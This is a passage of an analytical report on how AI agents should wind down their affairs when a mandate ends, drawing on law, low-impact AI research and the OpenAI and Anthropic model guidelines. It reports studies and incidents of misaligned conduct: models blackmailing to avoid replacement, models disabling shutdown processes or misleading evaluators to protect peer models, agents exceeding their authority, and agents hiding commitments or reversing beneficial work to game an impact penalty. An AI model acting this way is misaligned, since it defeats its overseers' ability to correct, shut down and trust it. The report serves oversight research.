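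Restoration, severance and denial of gains treat the 36-month contract differently. Restoration cancels all 30 remaining months if the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted. If the baseline is a competent replacement, restoration leaves the six months that an ordinary buyer would also have signed for. Severance leaves the contract in force but removes any clause that gives the agent a role in it. Denial of gains leaves the contract unchanged unless somebody profited from it improperly.

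Restoration has an obvious appeal, since it promises the principal a clean slate, but it can also undo the work that the principal wanted.

### Curing a patient and making her ill again

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to cure a patient and otherwise leave the world as it would have been without the system. In that world she would still be ill, so her recovery is itself a departure from the baseline. The system can cancel this departure by making her ill again, which is an extreme case of offsetting.

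Some invented scores show why a system might do this. It earns 10 points for curing the patient and loses 1 point for each day her condition differs from the baseline, in which she goes untreated and is ill for 30 days. If the system cures her and leaves her healthy, it scores 10 − 30 = −20. If it makes her ill again after one day, it scores 9. Doing nothing scores 0, so the highest-scoring plan is to cure her and then reverse the cure.

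The designers could reward the system for keeping the patient healthy instead of for curing her. If each healthy day earns 2 points, less the 1-point penalty, the system scores 30 by leaving her well and only 1 by making her ill after a day. This works as long as the system keeps collecting points. An agent whose mandate is ending earns nothing for later days. If its designers still judge it by how closely the world then matches the baseline, it again has an incentive to reverse the cure on the last day.

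The agent that rescued a vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt was also offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues designed their stepwise baseline partly to prevent offsetting. Once the agent has cured the patient, she is already healthy in the comparison world, so making her ill would count as a new effect.

However, the stepwise baseline also removes an incentive to clean up. In a 2020 post on the choice of baseline, Krakovna gave the example of a robot that opens the front door to go out for groceries. The robot receives the whole penalty for the open door, including the risk that a stranger walks in, when it opens the door. Closing the door later does not reduce that penalty. Krakovna distinguished this case from the vase by asking whether an effect is part of the task. The robot should not undo saving the vase, because that is its task, but it should close the door, because opening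 it was only a means of getting to the shop.

How long ago a change was made also matters. Naiff and Goel think some short-term offsetting is desirable, but warn that reversing a change made long ago may cause severe harm, because people may since have made decisions based on it. The cured patient may have gone back to work. The second supplier may have bought its $50,000 machine because it expected the firm to grow, and couldn't use the machine if the firm's purchases were restored to an earlier level.

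In a 2017 paper on low-impact AI, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein looked for a way to permit one large effect that people want while penalising others. In one of their examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AI systems each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each system calculates its own impact on the assumption that nobody will use the other's answer. The laser would then miss whatever coordinate it supplied, so neither system counts saving the planet as an impact it has to offset. The method requires people to know exactly which effect they want and to be able to divide the work, and a year's purchasing rarely meets those conditions.

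The competent-replacement baseline solves the problem only if an ordinary doctor would also have cured the patient. If the system found a cure that no ordinary doctor knew, she would still be ill in that baseline, and restoration would again require making her ill. Restoration would therefore undo more of the agent's work the better that work was.

The danger in a wind-down duty is general wording, because no sensible court would specifically order a vendor to infect a patient. A clause might, for example, require the vendor to return everything to the state it would otherwise have been in. An AI agent that followed this clause literally might cancel next month's deliveries, because nobody would have ordered them if the agent had never existed.

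### The case for severance

Severance avoids this problem by leaving the cured patient alone. The argument for it has several premises, and most need some qualification.

A wind-down duty starts from the claim that the principal only lends an agent its power, so the agent has no right to that power when the mandate ends. This is clearly true of credentials. But winding things up takes some authority, which is why American partnership law lets a dissolved partnership finish its existing business. An agent may similarly need permission to cancel an order after it has lost permission to place one. The claim does not cover the agent's reputation with suppliers, because the firm could not lend opinions that belonged to the suppliers.

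Severance also assumes that continued steering and ways back in are forms of this borrowed power. A stock target that the firm has never seen lets the departed agent make a decision that should now belong to the firm. But if the firm's new buyer examines the target and keeps it, the decision becomes the firm's, even though the number is the same. Severance therefore requires someone with current authority to adopt or replace what the agent designed, but it doesn't require the firm to delete all of it.

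A further premise is that the results belong to the principal, who asked for them and can change them later. This is true of a town with a finished bridge. It is less true of the firm still committed to $600,000 of purchases, which can get out only by paying the supplier. It is false for outsiders. A neighbour whose well was polluted by the builder never gave anyone a mandate, and an agreement between the town and the builder cannot settle the neighbour's claim.

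The case for severance alone also depends on undoing results being more trouble than it is worth. That is often true of old results that people have relied on, but not of scaffolding, test accounts, temporary files and leftover access, which are easy to remove and useful to nobody. A sensible duty should require this kind of cleanup as well as severance.

Finally, people must be able to tell steering from results. This is usually possible with a fixed contract or a running subagent. An automatic renewal clause is harder to classify. It commits the firm again on terms the agent chose, but the firm can prevent this by giving notice. In doubtful cases, it is most useful to ask whether the firm can now make the decision itself at a reasonable cost. If it can, disclosing the clause and its deadline may be enough.

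With these qualifications, severance is a good default for an agent that acted within its mandate. It is also practical, because the end of the mandate is sufficient reason to cut the agent's ties and the firm doesn't have to prove that anyone did wrong.

### When severance gives too little

Now suppose the supplier secretly paid the agent's vendor a 2% commission on the 36-month contract. The contract is worth $720,000 in all, so the commission is $14,400. Severance would end the agent's role and let the vendor keep the money. American agency law generally goes further, and lets a principal recover a secret commission and often cancel a contract that the other side obtained by paying one. (Software cannot owe money, so the firm would have to claim it from the vendor.)

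Severance is also too weak if the agent connected itself to the ordering system at 40 points, instead of the usual 10, to make it hard for the firm to leave. Cutting the connections does not cover the $18,000 cost of the extra 180 hours of engineering. And if the vendor had improperly used the firm's data to train another product, it would still have that product after losing access. Orders to delete a model, such as the one against Everalbum, address this problem.

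US courts have long denied illegal monopolies their gains. In a 1968 case about the United Shoe Machinery Corporation, the Supreme Court held that a remedy should end the illegal monopoly, deny the company what it gained from the violation, and leave no practices likely to create a monopoly again.

The recent case on Google's search engine shows how hard this is to apply. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search through contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. Google paid more than $26 billion for such placements in 2021. In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser and its AI assistant Gemini, and ordered it to share some of its search index and some data on how people use its results with qualified competitors.

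The ban on exclusive contracts resembles severance, since it ends the arrangements through which Google kept its rivals out. The data order partly denies Google its gains from those arrangements. The default placements had brought Google searches that its rivals never saw, and Google learned from them how to improve its results. Nobody could make Google unlearn this, but a court could give others access to some of the data.

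Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell Chrome, because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. He also rejected its request to ban all payments for default placement, because losing them could badly hurt browser makers and others who depended on the money. A later order limited default contracts to one year, much like a fixed term on an agent's mandate. Google appealed.

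Both refusals have counterparts in the purchasing agent's case. The firm can claim only for gains that came from the wrong. If 10 of the 40 connections were necessary, the vendor should pay for only 30. A court should also consider how the remedy would harm other people, so it should hesitate to cancel the supply contract if the supplier knew of no misconduct and has hired staff to fulfil the contract. Sharing data, however, would be a poor remedy for the firm, which wants fewer people to have its figures.

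### Holtman's hobby club

Restoration is even harder when the agent has influenced other people's plans. Holtman imagined that the agent running his simulated car factory had founded and subsidised a hobby club, whose members build petrol engines for fun. The engines go into the agent's cars. Holtman expected the agent to stop the subsidy once people ended production of petrol cars, but left open whether it may disband the club, and whether it must stop the members if they want to start another with their own money.

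The agent should stop buying the engines and end the subsidy, since the subsidy is paid for by a factory that no longer wants engines. But if the agent promised the members support, that promise is a commitment like any other. Suppose the club rents a room for $1,500 a month, the agent agreed to pay $900 of it, and the lease has four months to run. The factory should then pay the remaining $3,600 or negotiate a smaller sum.

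The agent should not disband the club. Founding a club doesn't give the founder a permanent right to close it, and the members may enjoy each other's company whether or not anyone buys their engines. If the agent holds a seat on the committee, it should resign, which ends its connection to the club without closing it. If the factory owns the room, it can ask for the room back after proper notice. That might end the club in practice, but the members could still meet somewhere else.

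The agent also should not prevent the members from founding another club. They never gave it a mandate, and how they spend their evenings is up to them. To prevent it, the agent would have to watch them and interfere with their plans long after people had told it to stop, so full restoration would require the agent to keep the power it is supposed to give up. A legislature can ban petrol engines for everybody if they are dangerous enough to ban.

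Perhaps nobody in the new club would have taken up engines without the agent, so the club is part of its leftover influence. By the test used throughout this report, the club is still only a lasting effect, because its members will change their hobby when they get bored with it. It would be more than a lasting effect if the club's secretary kept asking the agent what to build.

Holtman suggested property rights as a starting point for drawing the boundary. "Stop" might then mean minimising basic physical activity, such as motion and some kinds of energy conversion, in the parts of the world that the agent owns. This rule protects the members' own tools and money, and gives roughly the right answers to all three questions. But it might lead the agent to turn off the heating in a clubroom full of people. An agent could also evade the rule by giving an engine workshop to the club the day before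 the button press, since it would no longer own the workshop. US bankruptcy law deals with a similar trick by letting a trustee recover certain transfers that a debtor made in the two years before the bankruptcy. A wind-down duty could likewise require a review of the agent's recent gifts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of their models

Holtman's agent follows a formula. The developers of today's agents also describe in ordinary language how they want their models to behave, and some of these rules already cover part of what a wind-down duty could require.

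OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) lets a model carry out a long task without asking about every step, as long as it stays within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope defines which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI wants scopes in a form that a platform can check, such as a record with fields for permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost.

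OpenAI requires every scope to include a shutdown timer. When the timer expires, the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. This is close to Zittrain's step limit, but OpenAI's rules also cover subagents. A model may not create subagents or acquire resources unless its instructions explicitly authorise this. If it delegates work, it must ensure that its subagents, any third parties and their own subagents keep to the same scope and respect later changes, including requests to stop.

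Under further rules on side effects, the model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it should try to limit the damage that a sudden shutdown would cause. OpenAI's suggestions include backing up the current state, doing a trial run, and documenting what the model did and how to reverse it. The model also may not pursue self-preservation, or accumulate computing power, data or credentials, as ends in themselves.

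OpenAI prefers actions that the model can easily reverse itself to actions that the user would have to reverse. This saves the user trouble while the model is at work, but it could backfire when the mandate ends. The firm may then need to bring the model back to undo something, which would give the model influence again. The written reversal procedures reduce this risk, as long as a person or another agent can follow them.

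OpenAI's text also doesn't specify whether a maximum cost covers only spending before the timer runs out or all the spending the agent commits to. In its example of a business trip to London, the model may spend $4,000 and has 24 hours to make the bookings, so nearly all the cost is visible at once. But the purchasing agent's contract cost $120,000 during the agent's mandate and $720,000 over the contract's full term. For a wind-down duty, the limit has to apply to the full amount.

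OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company presents it as reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model must still respect agreed limits, such as those set for a trip to London, even when exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In another example, a model with permission to pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 must stop if the supplier's bank details change.

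In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) picked out two changes that matter more here. OpenAI added a note that the model should not get round restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which rules out a workaround like the one in Armstrong's grid, at least on paper. It also moved the rule on side effects from its highest level of authority, which no user can override, to a level at which users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted this second change, though the practical difference may be small, because a user could already agree to a wider scope. At the firm, it means a manager in a hurry could tell the agent not to worry about what it leaves behind.

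These are also targets that OpenAI's models do not yet fully meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance on side effects as considerations to balance against other aims, such as finishing the task quickly and effectively.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on procedures and more on character. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's new version has, if anything, widened this contrast. Anthropic gives very high priority to Claude not undermining people's legitimate ability to oversee, correct or shut down its models, and not seeking power in unauthorised ways. It hopes that Claude will use whatever power it has with restraint and cooperate when people revoke it. If Claude notices a process still running that no human is aware of, Anthropic encourages it to bring the work to an orderly close or get someone's attention. The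 constitution doesn't set a compulsory timer or list what an orderly close involves.

Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to dealing with dependence. It asks whether a person would endorse their reliance on Claude if they thought about it. For example, someone who asks for working code may reasonably not want to learn how to write it. But the firm's staff might have been happy, on reflection, to stop buying supplies, and might change their minds only when they had to start buying them again.

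Neither approach does much about influence that remains with other people. The suppliers will still trust the departed agent and remember its forecasts, and staff will still be out of practice. A lawful contract that the firm authorised also stays in force, even if the model carefully obeys the timer. Both companies mainly describe how a model should behave while it runs, and a model that has stopped cannot write to 25 suppliers or retrain a buyer.

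### Settling the purchasing agent's affairs

For the invented firm, people therefore have to do most of the wind-down work. In this example, the agent acted within its mandate, the firm owns the warehousing company, and nobody received a secret commission, so severance is the right standard, with some clearing up. Engineers cost $100 an hour, as before, while other staff cost $60 and lawyers $300.

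| What the agent left | Settlement | Cost | Date | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with $600,000 to run | Keep it, remove any clause naming the agent, and record the deadline for notice | $1,200 | Last day; if it renews, notice by the end of month 39 | The firm's lawyer, then its new buyer |
| 25 supplier contacts | Write to all 25 and introduce the new buyer; forward stray messages for 90 days | $750 | Letters before the last day | The new buyer; the vendor forwards messages |
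| Two subagents | Take them over, choose new targets and block messages from the old agent | $800 | Last day | The firm's engineers |
| Warehousing company | Cancel the agent's key and appoint a manager, then rent space directly and dissolve the company | $3,000 | Key on the last day; decision on dissolving within 60 days | The firm's lawyer |
| Forecasts held by three suppliers | Ask for deletion and send new forecasts on confidential terms | $300 | Last day | The new buyer |
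| 40 points in the ordering system | Replace the five urgent connections first, then the other 35 | $24,000 | Five before the last day; the rest within six weeks | The firm's engineers |
| Staff out of practice | Retrain two buyers for 80 hours each | $9,600 | Months 11 and 12 | The firm's head of purchasing |
| Administrator who would restore access | Require a second person's approval | $100 | Last day | The firm's head of IT |

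Whether to keep the contract is a commercial decision. Breaking it would cost the firm about $90,000 in damages on the earlier estimate, or $3,000 for each remaining month. The firm still needs supplies, so leaving makes sense only if another supplier is more than $3,000 a month cheaper, a saving of over 15%. Otherwise the firm loses little by staying, though it can't choose to buy less.

The firm could switch off the subagents instead of taking them over, but somebody else would then have to reorder the stock. If it takes them over, it should set their new permissions to expire after, say, 90 days, so that a person has to decide again whether the subagents are still useful. It should settle the warehousing company's debts and move the stock before dissolving the company.

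The requests about the forecasts will probably achieve the least, since they affect only the saved files. But the firm has no strong reason to insist on more, because the figures will soon be out of date. The vendor should delete the agent's own copy once the 90 days of forwarding are over and the firm has the list of recipients.

Some influence will remain, such as the five loyal suppliers' preference for the old agent.

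The settlement costs $39,750, apart from the supplies themselves. About 85% of that is spent on dependence, even though the contract is by far the largest commitment. The firm bears the whole cost unless its agreement with the vendor shifts some of it. If the agreement makes the vendor pay for whatever a competent replacement would not have left behind, the vendor owes $21,800: $18,000 for the 30 extra connections, $800 for the subagents and $3,000 for the warehousing company. The firm would have to negotiate that clause before the mandate began, while it could still choose another vendor.

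## Who carries out the duty and who checks it

The firm's settlement works only if somebody has a complete list of what the purchasing agent left behind. A fixed term might seem to remove the agent's reason to hide things. An agent that values only what happens before its deadline gains nothing from later influence, so it won't make the effort that preserving influence usually takes.

The agent maximises r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is its reward at step t and T is the last step of its mandate. Influence that takes effect only after T cannot change this sum.

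The reasoning is sound, but a 12-month mandate doesn't guarantee its premise. The mandate limits when the agent may act, but the agent's goals may extend further. If the firm asks for cheap supplies over the next three years, the agent has a reason to care about month 30 even though its authority ends in month 12. It may also care about what happens to other copies of the same model, which will still be running after it stops.

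The agent's developer also benefits from influence that lasts past the deadline. Suppose the developer tests two versions, customers renew the one that makes more connections to their systems, and the developer keeps that version. The more entrenched version then spreads, even if neither version values anything after its deadline.

An agent that really ignores everything after month 12 can also leave a great deal behind by accident. The discount on the 36-month contract saved the firm $6,000 during the mandate. The deadline makes this problem worse, because an agent that counts only those months considers the $6,000 and ignores the $600,000 the firm still has to pay.

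### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), for which the deadline argument comes much closer to working. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.

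The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0. The agent's text can influence the outside world only after the operator leaves, when the episode's rewards are already fixed. Power over the outside world therefore cannot increase the agent's reward for that episode.

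The agent also has to believe that events outside the room can't affect its reward. Its experience might fit two theories equally well: that its reward is what the operator gave, or that its reward is whatever the computer's memory ends up storing. Under the second theory, outside events could still affect the reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict an episode. A theory that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells divide the weight by 1,024. A theory that models the outside world as well as the room should need more cells, so the agent should come to reject it.

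Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless theories approaches 1. They assume that sufficiently accurate harmful theories always need more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The proof doesn't cover how the agent behaves before it settles on harmless theories. The agent would also have to consider so many possible worlds that they call the design "not remotely tractable".

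A purchasing agent cannot work in a sealed room, because its results depend on how suppliers respond to it throughout the year. The firm could instead have it propose contracts in short, closed episodes and leave people to sign them. But those people would still act on its advice outside the room. Cohen and colleagues accept that their agent has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell whether it is.

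Even if the design worked perfectly, the agent would be indifferent to what it left behind, so it would have no reason to preserve the 36-month contract or to warn anyone about it.

### Do AI models try to preserve themselves?

Experiments since 2025 give some reason to doubt that current models are indifferent to being replaced. That year Anthropic tested models as email agents at fictional companies. In one test, the agent faced both replacement and a conflict with the company's goals, and Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs.

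*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that researchers designed such tests to provoke rare behaviour by removing every ethical way out, nudging the model towards a particular response, or telling it that shutdown was imminent. The paper adds that Anthropic had not observed the blackmail in practice. It suggests that apparent self-preservation can be a side effect of pursuing a goal competently, since a switched-off agent cannot finish its task. If so, an agent whose task is complete would have less reason to resist shutdown.

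Models also protect other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the experiment used a fictional company in which one agent either evaluated another's performance or managed the server that stored the other's model. The agents had no instructions to protect each other and had only information about their past interactions. Every model still sometimes acted against its instructions, for example by giving misleading answers or disabling a shutdown process, at rates of up to 99%. The behaviour was stronger towards peers that had cooperated.

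Duke University's *im sorry hal i cant say that* (2026) offers two explanations for why models might protect another AI system, neither of which depends on friendship between them. The models may have absorbed patterns of loyalty and survival from human writing, or they may have overextended their safety training by treating the deletion of another AI system as harm. In either case, a firm that uses one AI agent to audit another's departure should have a person check the result.

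Some studies measure only what a model writes. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while constraining prompts reduced it in most. The paper interprets this language as reflecting how people write about survival. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), models under threat had to choose between two strategies and give both a public and a private explanation. Another AI system judged whether self-preservation drove the final choice. A model that preferred another option, such as asking its principal, could only refuse to answer.

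Training can make a model more or less likely to act against decisions that affect it. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on different sets of principles. A "virtuous" set, based on Aristotle, encouraged autonomy and self-worth, and a "subordinate" set encouraged obedience to human authority. They gave the models 240 scenarios in which staff emails revealed a decision that affected the model, such as a plan to replace it with a better one. The virtuous models acted against these decisions significantly more often, though the measure was broad and counted requests to reconsider as well as blackmail.

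The subordinate models were easier to misuse. A subordinate agent at the firm would probably leave quietly when its mandate ended, but it might also help a dishonest manager keep a contract off the list. Del Pinal and colleagues found this trade-off in models built on Qwen and Mistral, so other models might behave differently.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did not copy themselves elsewhere or look for other computers to run on. They exceeded their authority without taking obvious steps to survive shutdown. One real incident cannot settle whether agents will try to preserve themselves, but it is useful to consider alongside tests designed to provoke self-preservation.

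### Cleaning up gives the agent a reason to stay

A wind-down duty creates a conflict, because an agent needs time, money and authority to unwind its affairs, and these are what it is supposed to give up. For example, it must keep its mailbox open to forward stray messages for 90 days. If the agent may stay until everything is settled, each newly discovered commitment is a reason to stay longer.

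The agent doesn't have to be dishonest. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models to argue against shutdown by citing lost context, working relationships and unfinished work. An auditing model questioned them in 36 scenarios of up to eight turns each, and a judge scored their self-preservation from 1 to 10. One conversation scored 8 although the model neither refused to stop nor deceived anyone. A conscientious purchasing agent might make the same points truthfully.

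The firm can avoid most of the conflict by scheduling the work in months 11 and 12, while the agent still has its ordinary authority. If the firm scores the handover before the agent's last day, even an agent that ignores everything after that day has a reason to do it well.

The firm can give the agent a short extension, say 30 days, with a fixed budget and narrower powers, to deal with anything left over. The agent could cancel orders, answer questions and hand over files, but could not sign contracts or create subagents. When the 30 days end, a person takes over whatever remains. Forwarding mail doesn't require an agent, since the vendor can set up an automatic rule.

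### The agent, the firm or an administrator

The agent, the firm or an independent administrator could do the work. The administrator's role would resemble that of a liquidator winding up a company.

| Performer | Knowledge | Motive | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Best at first, but its memory may be incomplete | Uncertain, and it may gain from delay | Only what the firm extends |
| Firm | Poor without good records | Strong for its own losses, weak for other people's | Strong, as owner of the accounts and party to the contracts |
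| Administrator | Poor at first | Depends on how the firm pays | Whatever the firm or a court grants |

The firm should usually carry out most of the duty because it has the legal power and bears most of the losses from mistakes. It has less reason to act when outsiders bear the losses. For example, it gains little from warning the second supplier that the forecast it relied on for its $50,000 machine was too high.

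An administrator can consider those outsiders, but hiring one costs money. Forty hours at the lawyers' rate of $300 would cost $12,000 and raise the $39,750 settlement by about 30%. An administrator who charges by the hour also has a reason to keep finding work, so a fixed fee would be better. The expense is easier to justify if the agent set up companies, managers may have colluded with it, or the firm is closing down.

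For an ordinary purchasing agent, a sensible division of the work is for the agent to list its commitments, the firm to settle them, and an outsider to check a sample.

### Finding what the agent left off the list

The register should begin on the first day of the mandate. Each entry should give the date, the other party, the total cost over the term, the end date and the person who can cancel. The firm should keep the register where the agent can add entries but cannot change existing ones.

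The register works best if the agent can do little without it. The firm's bank could pay only invoices that match an entry, and its administrator could issue keys only to registered subagents. The purchasing agent would then have to register the 36-month contract before the first $20,000 payment. These checks would miss commitments that need neither money nor a key, such as a promise to favour one supplier next year.

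The firm could catch some of these by writing to all 25 contacts and asking what each believes the firm or the agent has promised. Under Delaware law, a dissolved corporation can give claimants a deadline of at least 60 days and bar the claims of those who miss it. A firm still in business generally has no such power, so its letters can gather information but can't extinguish claims. A supplier waiting for payment has good reason to reply, but one who hopes the firm will miss an automatic renewal has a reason to keep quiet.

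The firm also needs a search that does not start from the agent's list of its remaining influence. An auditor could look through bank payments, company registries, scheduled jobs and the agent's correspondence. The overlap between the auditor's findings and the agent's list gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed.

Suppose the register lists 30 items, and the search finds 16 of them plus four that are unlisted. The search has found 53% of the registered items. If it finds unlisted items at the same rate, there are about 7.5 in total, so three or four are not yet found. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate of unlisted items is probably too low if the agent hid some deliberately, because those are harder to find.

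### How much money to hold back

The firm can give the vendor a reason to disclose by withholding part of the vendor's fee until claims are likely to have surfaced. People who hire builders often hold back part of the payment in case defects appear, and buyers of companies put part of the price in escrow.

Take the secret commission of $14,400 that a supplier might pay the vendor on the 36-month contract. Let G be the vendor's gain from hiding it, W the sum withheld, and p the chance that the firm discovers it before releasing the money. If the firm finds out, the vendor repays G and forfeits W. Otherwise it keeps both. Compared with disclosure, hiding the commission brings the vendor an expected gain of

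(1 − p)G − pW.

Hiding stops paying when W is greater than G(1 − p)/p.

| Chance of discovery | Sum the firm must withhold |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than $129,600 |
| 30% | More than $33,600 |
| 60% | More than $9,600 |
| 80% | More than $3,600 |

The vendor earns $60,000 from the 12-month mandate, and if the chance of discovery is 10%, even withholding all of it would not be enough. If the firm withheld 10% of the fee, or $6,000, the chance of discovery would have to be above about 71%. Improving the search is therefore often a better use of money than increasing the deposit. American courts may also refuse to enforce a forfeiture that works as a penalty far above any reasonable estimate of the loss.

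Withholding the money for longer also helps. If the firm has a 5% chance of discovering the commission each month, its cumulative chance reaches 46% after 12 months and 75% after 27 months, when the notice to stop the contract renewing is due. The sum the firm must withhold drops from about $16,900 to $4,800, but the vendor waits longer for its money and will probably charge for that.

Withholding money mainly protects the firm. Holding the deployer (whoever puts the agent to work) liable gives it a reason to protect outsiders as well. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's unpredictability does not excuse its deployer from liability. Published incidents have shown that agents exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions, so the deployer should foresee that kind of harm, if not exactly how it happens. The paper cites the 2024 case *Moffatt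 v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

They also warn that strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, could discourage firms from using agents if the firms had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. An injured outsider still has to show whose agent caused the harm, which may be hard after the agent has gone.

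### Why the agent may not care about the money

All of this gives the vendor a reason to behave well, but the agent loses nothing when the firm keeps the vendor's $6,000, unless the vendor changes how it trains or selects its agents.

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should sometimes penalise AI systems directly, because people cannot perfectly control agents that act without asking. A capable agent can respond to a penalty without having feelings, as long as the penalty would set back one of its goals. But like a fine on an A-corp, the penalty works only if the agent can be identified, still exists and still needs what it would lose. The purchasing agent may no longer meet those conditions after month 12.

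A promise of money may not work even while the agent is running. Su gave two language models 60 office tasks under each of four conditions, making 240 runs. Two conditions included a message that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. With the same model and resources, the success rate was 86.7% with the message and 90.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). Su writes that "we cannot pay a language model," so the experiment tested the wording of an incentive, not an actual payment.

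### Records and incentives proposed in 2026

Blycha and colleagues propose an independent legal registry that ties each AI system to an identified person or company. Machine-readable legal instruments would set the limits of the system's authority, and software would check each action against those limits as the agent worked. The design includes governance records that outlast the agent and a way to revoke its authority. The firm could use such records to find out who had authorised the warehousing company, even after the vendor had deleted the purchasing agent.

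This is still a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation, a formal specification, a threat model and governance of the registry among their open questions. They also acknowledge a problem with participants outside the framework, such as a supplier whose agent has never registered.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional proposes permanent identifiers for agents, including those with no human owner. Authorities could then freeze a criminal agent's assets and bar it from legitimate business. One version would extend the ban to every ownerless agent based on the same model, so the penalty could outlast the agent that committed the crime. This version would punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and would deter an agent only if it cared what happened to the others. Hyperdimensional concedes that "we are nowhere near" building such a system.

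Su proposes using an agent's continued identity as the incentive. A ledger would record how long the agent had served and how well. Bonuses would sit in escrow until someone verified the work, and the agent would receive a further "tenure reserve" only if it stayed for a minimum number of reviews. Both the bonuses and the reserve would be computing resources, which an agent can use.

Su's model also shows why incentives weaken at the end of a mandate. Suppose careful work costs the agent 2 units more than careless work and raises its chance of success from 50% to 70%. The bonus is 10 units, but the principal verifies only half of the successes, so careful work raises the expected bonus by just 1 unit. The agent will work carefully only if it gives future rewards at least 40% of the weight of present ones. On the last day there are no future rewards, so the agent will work carelessly. If the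 principal verifies every success, careful work raises the expected bonus by 2 units, which covers the extra cost even without future rewards. Checks should therefore be strictest in the final weeks.

The evidence for the tenure incentive is weak. Su tested the full system only in a simulation, with 20 runs of 3,000 tasks. Removing the tenure incentive changed the return on resources by 0.1%, because the immediate bonus was already enough under the chosen settings. The simulation also used a formula to set how the agent responded to tenure, so it could not show whether a real agent would respond that way. The runs with real language models tested the wording of incentives and the allocation of computing resources, but not tenure.

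Su acknowledges that anything that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also gives it more to lose from termination. As a safeguard, Su proposes letting the principal reset the agent's identity easily and without negotiating. For a wind-down, it would also make sense to release the reserve after a clean exit instead of rewarding the agent for staying.

But a reward after the exit works only if the agent cares about what happens then, and the deadline argument rests on the assumption that it doesn't. An agent that hopes for another mandate has a reason to leave a complete register, but also a reason to leave behind suppliers who will ask for it by name.
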